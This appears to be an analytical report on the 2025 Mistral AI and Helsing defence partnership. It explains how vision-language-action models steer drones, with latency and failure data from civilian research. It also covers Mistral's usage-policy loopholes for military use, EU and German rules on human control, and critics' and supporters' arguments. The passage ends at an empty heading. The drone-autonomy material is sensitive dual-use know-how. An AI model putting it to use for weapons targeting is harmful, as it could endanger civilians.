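# Mistral AI's 2025 Defence Partnership with Helsing and European Military AI

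## What Mistral and Helsing agreed to build

Mistral AI is a French developer of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Helsing is a German defence company that started out in military software and now also makes strike drones, which fly into a target and explode. On 10 February 2025 the two companies announced that they would develop AI together for the defence of Europe. The work was to centre on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produce movement commands for a machine.

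Both companies were young and well funded. Sraders (2025), in *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop LLMs for defence*, put Mistral's valuation at €5.8bn after a €600m funding round in June 2024, and Helsing's at €4.95bn after it raised €450m that summer. Mistral was Europe's best-known developer of language models and, according to TNW's *Europe boosts military AI as Mistral and Helsing form defence tech alliance* (2025), many people considered it the continent's closest competitor to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Early in 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that was reportedly cheaper than ChatGPT and about as good, and Sraders wrote that this raised many questions about how Mistral would compete.

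Helsing was founded in 2021 and for most of its history sold only software, which, according to TNW, ran in battlefield simulations, in fighter jets and on drones in Ukraine. In December 2024, two months before the deal with Mistral, it began producing its own weapons, according to AIN's *Europe's most valued AI startups Mistral and Helsing partner* (2025). Its new product was a strike drone called the HX-2. Ukraine was already a customer. In *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*, Rozouvan (2025) reported that the Ukrainian government and Helsing agreed on 14 February to extend their work together. According to the same report, Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf said the company had delivered strike drones able to withstand electronic warfare, such as radio jamming.

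### The announcement and its gaps

The companies unveiled the partnership at the AI summit in Paris, and Helsing (2025) published the short announcement. The VLAs were meant to help "defence platforms" (vehicles, aircraft, vessels and weapons systems) understand their surroundings and communicate naturally with their operators, and to allow faster and more reliable decisions in complex situations. Helsing would contribute its experience with military AI and Mistral its generative models, to improve "human-AI collaboration on the battlefield". Most of the rest of the announcement is about Europe. Scherf and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both spoke of European strength and leadership in AI. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, came closest to discussing the engineering when he spoke of AI systems and people working together in the physical world.

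The companies did not disclose:

- what the deal was worth, or whether any money changed hands
- how long it would run
- whether either company could do similar work with someone else
- who would own the resulting models
- which platforms would carry them
- what limits, if any, the partners had agreed on their use (Mistral's usage policy, its published rules for customers, is a separate document)

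On the same day, Cranny-Evans (2025) noted in *Helsing and Mistral announce vision-language-action AI partnership* that the press release gave no further detail of how the partnership would work. The release did not say which platforms would use a VLA, which leaves room for guesswork. Helsing mentioned its strike drones and its electronic warfare work for the Eurofighter jet, but only as examples of its expertise. Cranny-Evans suggested a different use, in uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed one and need to talk to its pilot. The announcement is consistent with any of these uses, and with a ground robot.

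Some of the coverage also blurred the technical side. The headline of Sraders' article describes the two companies as developing large language models for defence. A language model produces text that a person reads and may or may not act on, while a VLA's output moves a machine.

### How a camera image becomes a movement

A language model works on tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. Given a sequence of tokens, it predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Researchers turned this into a method for controlling robots by putting images in at one end and reading movements off at the other. Take a small civilian drone with a camera and the instruction "follow the road":

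1. The camera takes a picture. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A smaller network, the projector, converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
2. Software splits the instruction into tokens and joins them to the image patches in one sequence.
3. The language model predicts the next few tokens, just as it would in a chat. Here, though, each token stands for a speed: one for forward flight, one for sideways, one for up or down, one for turning.
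4. Software looks up which speeds the tokens stand for and passes them to the flight controller, which adjusts the motors. The camera takes another picture and the cycle starts again.

The third step has to represent speeds, which can take any value, with a finite vocabulary of tokens. The usual solution is to divide the range of speeds into 256 equal intervals and give each its own token. If the drone can fly at anything from −10 to +10 metres per second, each interval is 20 ÷ 256, or about 0.08 m/s. Counting from 0, forward flight at 5 m/s falls in interval 192. If the road bends right and the drone has to move sideways at 1 m/s to follow it, that speed falls in interval 140. The rounding error of a few centimetres per second is too small to matter for a drone flying above a road.

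The method comes from research on robot arms. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that Google had trained to answer questions about pictures and trained them further on demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. A typical output begins 1 128 91 241. The first number shows whether the task is over, and the next three set how far the arm moves its hand along each axis. During robot tasks, the software let the model choose only valid action tokens, so that it could not respond in prose. The team also kept ordinary web images and text in the training mix, which helped the robot carry out commands that were not in the robot data, such as picking up the smallest object or the one nearest to another object.

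A year later, *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it on their own computers. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It beat a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2 by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. It also changed the range that the 256 steps cover. The range now runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of movements in the data, rather than from the smallest to the largest, so that a few extreme movements don't widen every step and make the control coarse.

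Newer models often drop the steps. The review *Physical AI* (2026) describes designs in which an extra output network produces the movement as continuous numbers, either directly or by sampling from a range of plausible movements. Mistral and Helsing have not disclosed which design they chose.

### Why size and speed matter

Rounding is a much smaller problem than delay. Suppose a faster drone flies at 20 m/s and its model puts out five commands a second. The drone travels 4 metres between commands. If a tree comes into view just after the camera takes a picture, the drone flies 4 metres closer before the model receives an image of the tree, and the model then has to process that image.

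Early VLAs were about this slow, and they needed large computers. Brohan and colleagues ran theirs in a data centre and sent the commands to the robot over a network. The 55-billion-parameter version produced one to three commands a second, and a 5-billion version about five. *OpenVLA* produced about six a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. A network connection is adequate for a kitchen robot, but Liu, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenFlyV2* that it makes a drone's steering depend on whether the link is up and how long signals take. Jamming makes failure likely, so there is good reason to run a military drone's model on board.

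The weight a drone can carry then limits how powerful its computer can be, and therefore how large a model it can run. In *VLA-AN*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ruled out a more powerful robotics computer because it would have weighed down their drones and shortened their flights. They chose the smaller Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, which added about 80 grams. On it, a 7-billion-parameter model took 0.110 seconds per token and a 2-billion-parameter model took 0.032 seconds. A four-token command, like the one in the road example, would take 0.44 seconds with the larger model and 0.13 seconds with the smaller one, not counting the time needed to process the image.

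Programming a model efficiently helps as much as shrinking it. Wu and colleagues cut the full cycle from about 4.1 seconds to 0.49, mostly by speeding up the vision encoder, part of which had been running on the board's slow main processor. In *VLN on the Fly* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model on the same type of board took 0.79 seconds to locate a named object in the picture. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) reports timings from a workstation graphics card, which is far more powerful than anything a small drone can lift. The table converts these times into distances travelled at 20 m/s, a speed chosen for illustration and not used in the researchers' flights.

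| System | Parameters | Computer | Time per output | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 billion | on the drone | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 to 7 billion | on the drone | 0.49 s | 10 m |
| *VLN on the Fly* | 2 billion | on the drone | 0.79 s | 16 m |
| *Fly as Instructed*, own model | 0.8 billion | workstation | 0.09 s | 2 m |
| *Fly as Instructed*, drone version of OpenVLA | 7.5 billion | workstation | 0.21 s | 4 m |

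Some designs are far slower. The model in *ImagineUAV* (2026) first generates a short video of what the drone would see if it obeyed the instruction, then works out the flight path from the video. This takes 6.2 seconds, in which a drone at the same speed would travel 124 metres.

The danger is somewhat less than the distances suggest. Between outputs, the flight controller keeps the drone level and on its last course. Liu and colleagues' model also plans twelve short movements at a time and computes the next twelve while the drone is flying the current ones. Wu and colleagues added a separate module that uses a depth camera to adjust the path around obstacles without waiting for the language model. But anything that depends on understanding the scene, such as noticing that the road has forked, still has to wait for the language model.

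### Results on civilian drones

Liu and colleagues probably ran the most demanding of the recent flight tests. They trained their model entirely on simulated and rendered scenes, then tested it on a commercial quadcopter at four real sites. An operator entered an instruction naming one or two landmarks, and nobody touched the controls after that. The drone had to pass the landmarks in the right order and stop near the correct one within a time limit. It succeeded in 48 of 100 flights. In simulation, where success meant stopping within 25 metres of the goal, the model succeeded 62.9% of the time in places it had trained on and 52.7% in new ones. The best of four competing models reached 38.9% and 36.7%, and none of the four could run on the drone's computer.

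Other teams report much higher figures. Wu and colleagues' best result was 98.1%, for flying to a named object, and they reached 85.7% on long routes with several stages. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports success in 91 of 101 real trials, with some of the failures caused by blurred images from the moving camera. *VLN on the Fly* reports that the drone reached its object in 13 of 15 flights (87%), all from the same starting point and with three objects, a bin, a chair and a fire extinguisher. With so few flights, the true success rate could be anywhere from 62% to 96%. Finding a chair from a fixed starting point is also much easier than passing two landmarks in order, so the 48% and 87% figures don't show which model is better.

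The tests also bear on the announcement's other two aims. Liu and colleagues' model uses the same network to steer the drone and to answer questions about what the camera shows. Given a phrase describing an object, it marked the correct object in 67.1% of cases, compared with 61.6% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. Its distance estimates were off by an average of 47 metres, slightly better than GPT-5.5's. A model small enough for a drone can therefore describe the drone's surroundings to an operator, though the operator would need to know about its errors.

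### Where the models fail

Unfamiliar scenes are the best-documented weakness. When Wu and colleagues trained their model only on conventional computer graphics, its success rate at finding objects fell from 92.2% on familiar data to 70.3% on unfamiliar data, which consisted mostly of real scenes. When they trained it on a mix of real footage, graphics and photorealistic reconstructions, the rate fell only from 99.2% to 97.6%. Better data evidently helps a lot, but it is harder to collect for a front line than for a kitchen or a campus, because a front line changes from week to week and the other side has every reason to make it look unfamiliar.

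Drones do worse even with simple unfamiliar targets. In *Exp2VLA* (2026), a drone flew to coloured shapes, with success rates between 62.6% and 68.0% for those in its training data but an average of only 51.7% for new pairings of colour and shape. A more compact model had a success rate of just 46.6% with a single object in the scene, so the small models that drones need can be less accurate. Drones can also fail to stop at the goal. With one version of Liu and colleagues' model, 68.4% of simulated flights entered the goal area at some point, but only 57.1% ended successfully.

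Misread instructions may be the more serious fault for a military user, though the evidence comes from robot arms. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that scored 95% on a standard set of tasks. Modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle and the arm's starting position reduced their success rate to below 30%. Changing the instruction made little difference because the models tended to ignore it completely. They could still score 95% on the standard tasks because the layout of a familiar scene was enough to identify the task. *LangGap* (2026) rules this out by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction. π0.5, a leading VLA that scores over 95% on the standard tasks, succeeded in 29.3% of cases when the instruction named a different object and in none when it named a different target location.

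Models can also be too sensitive to wording. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning cut π0.5's success rate on two-armed tasks by 63.6% relative to its normal rate. In the road example, a drone that paid too little attention to wording would keep following the road after an operator had told it to follow the river. A drone that was too sensitive to wording might do well with "follow the road" and badly with "keep to the road". Nobody has shown that drone models share these faults to the same degree, but they use the same basic method, and a high average score would not reveal the problem. The aim of "more reliable" decisions has the least public evidence of the three in the announcement.

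### What has come of the partnership

Very little about the partnership is public. Mistral's April 2026 customer page, *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense*, restates the announcement of fourteen months earlier almost point by point and names no model, test or deployment. As of early December 2026, the partnership has no publicly known product. The lack of public information does not prove that the project stalled, because military work often stays secret and a technical paper with authors from both companies could exist without either having advertised it.

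Mistral has meanwhile shown that it can build this kind of model. In July 2026 it introduced a navigation model with 8 billion parameters, which steers a robot using a single ordinary camera and a plain-language instruction. According to Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate*, the model marks the point in the camera picture where the robot should go next, and gives a distance and direction only when that point is out of view. Mistral trained it on about 400,000 simulated journeys. It succeeded in 76.6% of cases on a standard test in unfamiliar buildings, and runs on flying, wheeled and legged robots. The model sounds close to what Helsing would want, but Mistral states that it built the model entirely in-house, and the uses it lists are manufacturing, delivery, logistics and hospitality. Reuters' *Mistral launches first robotics model in physical AI push* (2026) likewise describes it as part of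 a push into factories and warehouses. Mistral also calls it the company's first model for this purpose, which suggests that it had not yet finished a joint model with Helsing, although secret work may not count.

Helsing's products give no better evidence. The HX-2 was in production before the partnership existed. *DSEI 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025) reported that in September 2025 Helsing announced software for directing swarms of reconnaissance and strike drones, meant to let fewer operators control more drones, and that its partner on the project was the Danish company Systematic. The system combines Helsing's Altra software with Systematic's command software.

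## Who sets the limits on military use

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in the version effective 28 November 2025, bars users from generating content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", but it does not apply to products that run on a customer's or a partner's infrastructure, or to Mistral's open-source models. Armed forces tend to want sensitive software on their own computers, so these exclusions exempt much of the military use that the ban appears to cover.

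Mistral also lists the ban, oddly, under illegal activities, alongside drug and human trafficking. The same line bans content about running energy, transport and water systems. The plainer reading is that Mistral wants neither subject on its platform because mistakes in either can injure people. But military work and running these systems are both legal, so a lawyer could argue that only unlawful military uses break the rule.

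### The policy on the day of the deal

The terms in force on 10 February 2025 were Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), which Mistral's legal team signed two days before the Helsing announcement. The heading of the usage policy at the end of the file is dated 6 February 2024, while the rest of the file is dated 6 February 2025, so either the date is a mistake or Mistral had left an older text unchanged. The policy contains the same military ban as the later version but not the explicit exclusions.

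Even so, the deal probably did not break the policy. The policy covered services on Mistral's own platform, such as its chatbot and developer service, and a model on board a drone is not on that platform. The policy set rules for users of those services and did not limit what Mistral itself could build. Any other written agreement between Mistral and a customer also overrode the general terms, so a contract with Helsing could have set different rules.

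A vision-language-action model needs training before it can fly anything. If Helsing's engineers had trained one through Mistral's developer service as ordinary customers, they would have broken the policy's ban on using the service for weapons development. A written agreement could have allowed it, but it is not publicly known whether the partners have such an agreement.

A reader of the policy in February 2025 could still have reasonably concluded that Mistral stayed out of military work. By November, Mistral had added the sentence on exclusions, which mostly spelled out what the scope already implied. Mistral had already treated use outside its platform separately. Its *Terms of service* for cloud customers, in circulation by October 2024, replaced the platform's terms with a shorter set of rules. One rule barred customers from using the models to harm third parties, which would exclude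 most weapons if taken literally.

The policy has barely changed since. *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026), from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, records three small edits effective 11 June 2026: a new product name, a new form for reporting violations and a vaguer promise about how quickly Mistral will act on reports. ConductAtlas found the scope unchanged in September, and the policy still had the June date when the service last captured it on 21 October.

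### Four cases

An officer who asks Mistral's public chatbot for help planning an ambush breaks the company's usage policy. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* require users to follow that policy, and Mistral can suspend or close the officer's account. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) also require organisations that use the products on Mistral's servers to follow the policy, and Mistral may monitor them automatically. A ministry that bought accounts for its staff would therefore have to follow the ban unless its contract made an exception.

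France has the equipment to run the model on its defence ministry's own servers. The ministère des Armées' *L'IA enjeux de défense* describes a classified supercomputer at Suresnes, near Paris, that can process secret data. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms for Use of Mistral AI Products on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) sets the standard rules for such customers and contains no general military ban. The customer must report any leak of the model immediately. Mistral may carry out one audit a year, at ten working days' notice, with access to the customer's premises and computers. If an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral can charge extra fees or order the customer to destroy the copies. A defence ministry seems unlikely to let a supplier's auditor into a classified computing centre, so military contracts may well change this clause.

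Audio products are an exception, because customers who use them agree to follow Mistral's usage policy even on their own infrastructure. Mistral seems to have had voice cloning and fraud in mind, but the clause refers to the whole policy, including the military ban. This could matter for an aircraft like the one Cranny-Evans imagined, which talks to the pilot of a crewed jet. If its voice came from a standard Mistral audio model, the ban might apply to the voice but not to the model steering the aircraft. However, the policy itself excludes customer infrastructure, so Mistral would have to settle which clause prevails.

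The policy is even less likely to apply to a model built into a Helsing drone. The drone's computer belongs to Helsing or to the army that bought the drone, so it probably counts as customer infrastructure. A jointly developed model may not even be a "Mistral AI product" under the standard terms. In that case, the only rules between the two companies are those in their own contract, which they have not published.

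People who download open weights have the fewest obligations. On its documentation page *Model weights*, Mistral AI says that the Apache 2 licence permits use of several of its models "without any constraints", and that it has not tuned its open models for safety. According to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* (2025), Mistral released a new family of models under the same licence in December 2025, including a series of small ones. The small models are the relevant ones for drones, whose computers have so far run models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Anyone who downloaded one would still need to train it to output movements, but could do so without asking Mistral.

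Some of Mistral's other models have slightly stricter licences. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, Mistral AI's official description of a 128-billion-parameter model, makes an exception for companies with large revenue and forbids uses that violate third parties' rights. It does not ban military use. ConductAtlas's *Prohibited Use Categories* quotes a ban on weapons development from this description, but the official text contains no such sentence.

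An open-weight licence can ban military use, but Mistral has chosen not to include such a ban. The terms on which Microsoft offers Meta's Llama models, for example, forbid uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". Such a clause would give the developer grounds to act against a company that broke it, though it would not stop an army that ignores licences.

### What applies where the policy stops

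Contracts are the most direct remaining limit. Mistral could use any of them to bar a model from choosing targets, and its audit right would let it check compliance. Its standard terms include no such ban. According to an extract published by ConductAtlas, Mistral's commercial terms make customers solely responsible for activities connected with their own infrastructure. They also require customers to obey the export controls and sanctions of the European Union, the United States and Singapore. France and Germany require a government licence for weapons exports, so they have more say than Mistral over who receives a finished drone.

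The rules are harder to understand when a cloud company or reseller supplies the model. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) forbid uses that violate "any of our policies", yet the usage policy excludes partners' infrastructure. Mistral can suspend a customer whose use might harm anyone, but it has no access to the infrastructure or the data, so it would have to learn of the harm from someone else. If a customer can access a model's weights, Mistral also marks each copy so that it can trace leaks, but the mark doesn't show what anyone does with the copy.

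European AI law adds few limits on military use. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company (Article 2(3)). Its human-oversight requirements, which cover software that screens job applicants, therefore do not apply to armed military drones. Lawmakers reasoned that national security is a matter for member states and that international law is a better framework for lethal force.

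Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers part of Mistral's business. It would apply if the company sold the same navigation model to a delivery firm, and it applies to the general-purpose models that Mistral offers to everyone. Mistral's *Additional Terms* accordingly make Mistral responsible for its own models and the customer responsible for whatever it builds from them.

The law of armed conflict applies to the drone. It requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take precautions. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. France and Germany are both parties to the protocol. The duty to carry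 out this review falls on the state rather than on Helsing or Mistral, and the state does not have to publish the result.

Vision-language-action models make these reviews difficult. A reviewer has to know how the weapon will behave, and a model with the language faults already seen in robot arms could pass a test and still misread an order in use. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour, so an earlier review may no longer hold.

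Political declarations are a weaker limit because they are addressed to states and create no duties that a court could enforce against a supplier. In the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states affirm that military AI must comply with international law and remain accountable, including through "a responsible human chain of command and control". The Paris declaration of February 2025, from the same month as the Helsing deal, specifically concerns human control of AI-enabled weapons.

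### Mensch's case for leaving it to governments

Arthur Mensch defends the gap in Mistral's rules on principle. In AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (28 May 2026), he said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He argued that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to make them than a company that supplies one technology, and that soldiers know their job and its dangers. A supplier can still choose its customers. AFP contrasted his position with that of Anthropic, which had tried to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

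There are good reasons for governments to set these limits. Voters can remove a government, and parliaments and courts can question a ministry in ways they cannot question a start-up's terms of service. A supplier that could forbid particular operations would hold an unelected veto over national defence, and would know very little about the operations it was judging.

But a ministry's right to decide how it fights does not oblige any company to equip it, and a company that chooses its customers is already judging how its products should be used. Mensch accepts this. However, Mistral can choose its customers for only part of its output. It can refuse an army's request for a contract, but it cannot stop an army from downloading its open models.

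The Helsing deal also fits the argument badly because Helsing is a company. Mistral chose Helsing as a partner, and if a joint model goes into a drone, Helsing will choose which governments can buy the drone. The contract could give Mistral a say in those sales, but Mistral has not said whether it does. Mistral also knows more than any ministry about how its models fail, which is a reason for it to set some technical limits even if the political limits are up to governments.

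### Germany's definition of human control

Deferring to a ministry works best when the ministry has set clear limits, and Germany, Helsing's home country and one of its customers, has not. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), a September 2026 article for the investigative outlet CORRECTIV, describes the German armed forces' new AI concept. The concept commits Germany to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of weapons, but states that human control is not the same as human interaction. Eckert reads this as allowing a weapon to act on its own as long as a person is involved at some point in the process from finding a target to attacking it.

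The defence ministry replied that people keep the decision to use military force, and that how far partly autonomous functions may go depends on the case. For example, it said, a ship's defences could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on their own once a person had released them. It said suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue soldiers who had been cut off could also go ahead without further human interaction. The ministry was asked which decisions in the chain a person must always make, but did not say.

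Defending a ship against missiles differs from attacking enemy positions on land. Navies have used automatic missile defences for decades because a crew may have only seconds to react and a missile is hard to mistake for a civilian vessel. In an attack on land, civilians may be nearby, or the soldiers there may surrender after the commander has released the weapon, and a person or a machine must be able to detect either situation.

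How much Germany has changed its position is debatable. In 2020 the government told parliament that people must decide on, control and take responsibility for the deployment "as such", including its limits and conditions. A commander who switches on a ship's defences arguably meets this requirement. The government also said then that the decision to use lethal force must remain with a person. The rescue example satisfies this only if releasing the weapon counts as the decision for every shot that follows.

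The vagueness is awkward for Mensch's argument. If the supplier leaves the limit to the ministry and the ministry decides case by case, a company can design a weapon before anyone has publicly said what the weapon may do on its own. The ministry may have good reasons for flexibility, and a supplier would not necessarily set better limits, but the public then has no stated limit by which to judge either of them.

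### Helsing's position

Helsing's executives speak more firmly about human control than the German concept does. In June 2026 Antoine Bordes, by then the company's chief scientific officer, told students that AI is an aid and that the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands". According to École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military must serve to defend our European democratic values* (2026), he added that engineers can build interfaces that require several military experts to approve a decision. A supplier can build that limit into the product whatever its terms of service contain. Yet he also said that "we are not the decision-makers", which is close to Mensch's view, and that pilots would in future intervene only when necessary.

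In November 2026 Helsing introduced Clarity, a platform with such an approval step. It combines information from drones, satellites, sensors and written reports, maps possible enemy equipment and positions, and prepares the data for a suitable weapon. According to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026), which draws on Reuters and Helsing's announcement, an operator checks the evidence, decides whether to engage each item and must approve any transfer to a weapon. Helsing named no military customers and did not say when Clarity would enter service.

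Clarity is a decision-support system. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The operator approves a target before the weapon receives it, so this approval does not control what a drone does after launch, when a vision-language-action model would be operating. Requiring approval also does not guarantee careful review. Clarity runs hundreds of AI agents in parallel, and an operator who receives targets faster than anyone could check them may approve most of them. Clarity runs on the customer's infrastructure, and Helsing says that customers keep authority over the models and the system's operation, so how carefully operators review targets will depend largely on the armed forces that buy it.

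## How Europeans responded

The partnership drew very little public reaction. Europeans have argued far more about Helsing's strike drone, the Swedish investor who chairs the company and, since May 2026, whether Mistral should defend the use of AI in war. They have rarely mentioned the February 2025 agreement in that later argument.

### The first reactions

Early coverage stressed European strength. TNW's headline was about Europe boosting its military AI, and AIN wrote of stronger European defence. TNW described the deal in the context of fears of Russia and Donald Trump's threats to NATO, and Sraders added that many defence insiders expected the second Trump administration to be more protectionist and less supportive of Europe. Neither quoted anyone outside the two companies.

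France's armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, gave a speech on defence AI alongside the same summit that day. According to his ministry, he announced the ambition to take the lead in AI in Europe. This matches the companies' message, but he was not commenting on their deal.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop AI-driven defence systems* classes the deal as a hazard, meaning that the deal could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. The label is weak evidence of opposition, because an AI system wrote both the entry's summary and the reasons for the label, and the OECD warns readers not to report them as its official view. According to the summary, the companies are jointly developing autonomous drones, but they never announced this.

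Searches in English and French found no statements about the deal from politicians, campaign groups, trade unions or Mistral employees. Some may exist, especially in German or inside Mistral, but the searches found nothing like the public protests by Google staff against military work. This may be partly because the companies disclosed so little for opponents to object to.

### The case for European suppliers

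Supporters of European military AI base their case on Russia's war on Ukraine. In *L'Europe face au tournant de la DefTech*, written for the French institute Ifri, Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) describe the war as a laboratory in which software makes cheap hardware formidable. They put Ukraine's 2025 purchases of small piloted drones at up to 4.5 million, for more than $2.6bn, or just under $600 each. Ukraine's Delta system combines data from drones, satellites, radars and ground units, and lets commanders direct strikes within minutes.

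They argue that Europe is badly placed for this kind of war. It produced no technology giants, and its armies and companies built separate systems that don't work together. They consider Europe totally dependent on outside suppliers for computing platforms, infrastructure and de facto standards. The United States offers its allies equipment, software and military doctrine as a package, and an army that adopts all three will find it hard to change supplier later.

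Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, illustrates the dependence on American companies that concerns supporters. Ukrainian officials wanted wider coverage inside Russia in 2026 to help them strike missile launchers, and in September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, urged Musk to provide it. In Rozouvan (2026), *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, a defence industry source said that Helsing's HX-2 drone works without Starlink, so it can hit targets near Donetsk that other drones cannot reach. The source referred to "our end-users" and so probably had a commercial interest.

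The argument supports European suppliers in general more than it supports this partnership. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde warn governments against reducing the new industry to a few "champions". They want many kinds of company, open standards so that armies can combine products from different makers, and shared military data for training and testing models. A private agreement between two of Europe's best-funded start-ups could fit into such a system or work against it. Papaemmanuel also sits on the board of Defense Angels, a network of investors in defence start-ups.

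Helsing is a European company with some American shareholders. Deutscher (2026), in *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation*, named four of them, JPMorganChase, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Iconiq, among the investors in Helsing's July 2026 funding round, which amounted to about a tenth of its value. Shareholders with stakes that small can't switch off a drone the way a network operator can cut a satellite link, so the sovereignty argument still holds, but American investors are helping to fund Europe's effort to depend less on the United States.

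### Responsibility, secrecy and private money

The fullest recent statement of the critics' case comes from info.nodes, an Italian investigative group. In *AI: Seek and Destroy*, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) concede that weapons that attack without a further human command are old. Germany had a torpedo in 1943 that followed the sound of ships' propellers, and in 1979 the US Navy unveiled a sea mine that fired at submarines by itself. Those weapons responded to a fixed physical signal, whereas an AI model classifies objects and estimates which are probably targets, so it helps determine whom to strike, where and when. They object that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system puts the mine and the AI model in the same category.

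They also fear that human approval will become a formality. They cite Israel's targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, and write that oversight of these often amounts to a "rubber stamp" lasting seconds. This is evidence of how approval can fail under pressure, but it doesn't show how anyone uses Helsing's products.

Ukrainian soldiers told DW (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026) that the HX-2's AI can identify a target and that the drone flies on by itself once the pilot confirms it. The AI cannot tell whether the target has already been destroyed. DW watched four soldiers operate a single drone, which leaves the pilot time to check the target properly. The worry that operators will approve targets without checking them properly is stronger for Helsing's swarm software, where each operator would have more drones to watch.

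The critics have a good case on secrecy. Carrer and colleagues describe a market dominated by "opaque actors", and the Mistral deal fits that description because its terms are undisclosed. Some military secrecy is legitimate, since publishing a list of a drone's weaknesses would help Russia, but that does not explain why the partners have not even said who would own their models.

Critics and supporters largely agree on the facts about investors. Carrer and colleagues describe large amounts of private capital and NATO funds going into defence start-ups as investors drop their taboos about weapons. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde report that the new companies develop products with their own or investors' money, confident that governments will order them later. Both writers think this makes the companies faster, and they want states to fund more work before placing orders. To a critic,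 it means investors help decide which weapons are developed before any parliament has voted on them.

Some of the criticism is more loosely argued. When Helsing launched Clarity, its targeting platform, at the Berlin venue Kraftwerk in November 2026, HEIST's *Why Did an Arms Firm Just Unveil Its AI Targeting System* (2026) asked whether the city's nightlife should host arms companies. The article opens with deaths in Gaza and Iran and connects them to Lavender and the American system Maven, neither of which Helsing made.

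### The musicians who left Spotify

The best-known protest against Helsing came from the music business. Daniel Ek, co-founder of the Swedish streaming service Spotify and its chief executive at the time, invested more than $100m in Helsing in 2021 through his investment firm, Prima Materia. Prima Materia led a further €600m funding round in June 2025, by which time Ek was Helsing's chairman.

Artists began to leave Spotify within weeks. The Fader's *All the artists leaving Spotify* (2025) dates the record label Kalahari Oyster Cult's decision to 26 June and the American band Deerhoof's to 30 June. "We don't want our music killing people," Deerhoof wrote. Xiu Xiu and the Australian band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard followed in late July, and the British group Massive Attack on 17 September. Much of the early protest therefore came from outside Europe. The largest European group, a collective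 of more than 160 Basque musicians and bands, announced a boycott in mid-November. None of the statements The Fader quotes mentions Mistral.

Some of Spotify's critics had grievances besides military AI. Jamie Stewart of Xiu Xiu complained about sound quality and pay in *Musicians keep leaving Spotify in protest of CEO's defense investments* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. Spotify and Helsing both declined to comment for the report. Some protesters also believed that Israel was using Helsing's technology in Gaza. *Behind the Spotify boycott*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), found no evidence of this. The EBU traced the confusion partly to Massive Attack, which announced that it was leaving Spotify at the same time as it announced its support for a cultural boycott of Israel, although the band said the two causes were separate. In Spain, activists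 threw red paint over an FC Barcelona shop because Spotify sponsors the club.

Helsing replied in September that it supplied its technology only to European countries, for deterrence and for Ukraine's defence against Russia. A Spotify employee, writing from an official account, called Spotify and Helsing "totally separate companies". The companies are separate, but this does not address the objection of musicians to what Ek did with a fortune made from streaming.

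The boycott had no visible effect on either business. Spotify reported more than 700 million monthly users for the third quarter of 2025, with revenue and paid subscriptions both up 12% from a year earlier. Ek announced that he would step down as chief executive in January 2026 and become executive chairman. Spotify said the change was unrelated to the controversy. Helsing's valuation rose from about $12bn in June 2025 to $18bn in July 2026.

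### Does the HX-2 work?

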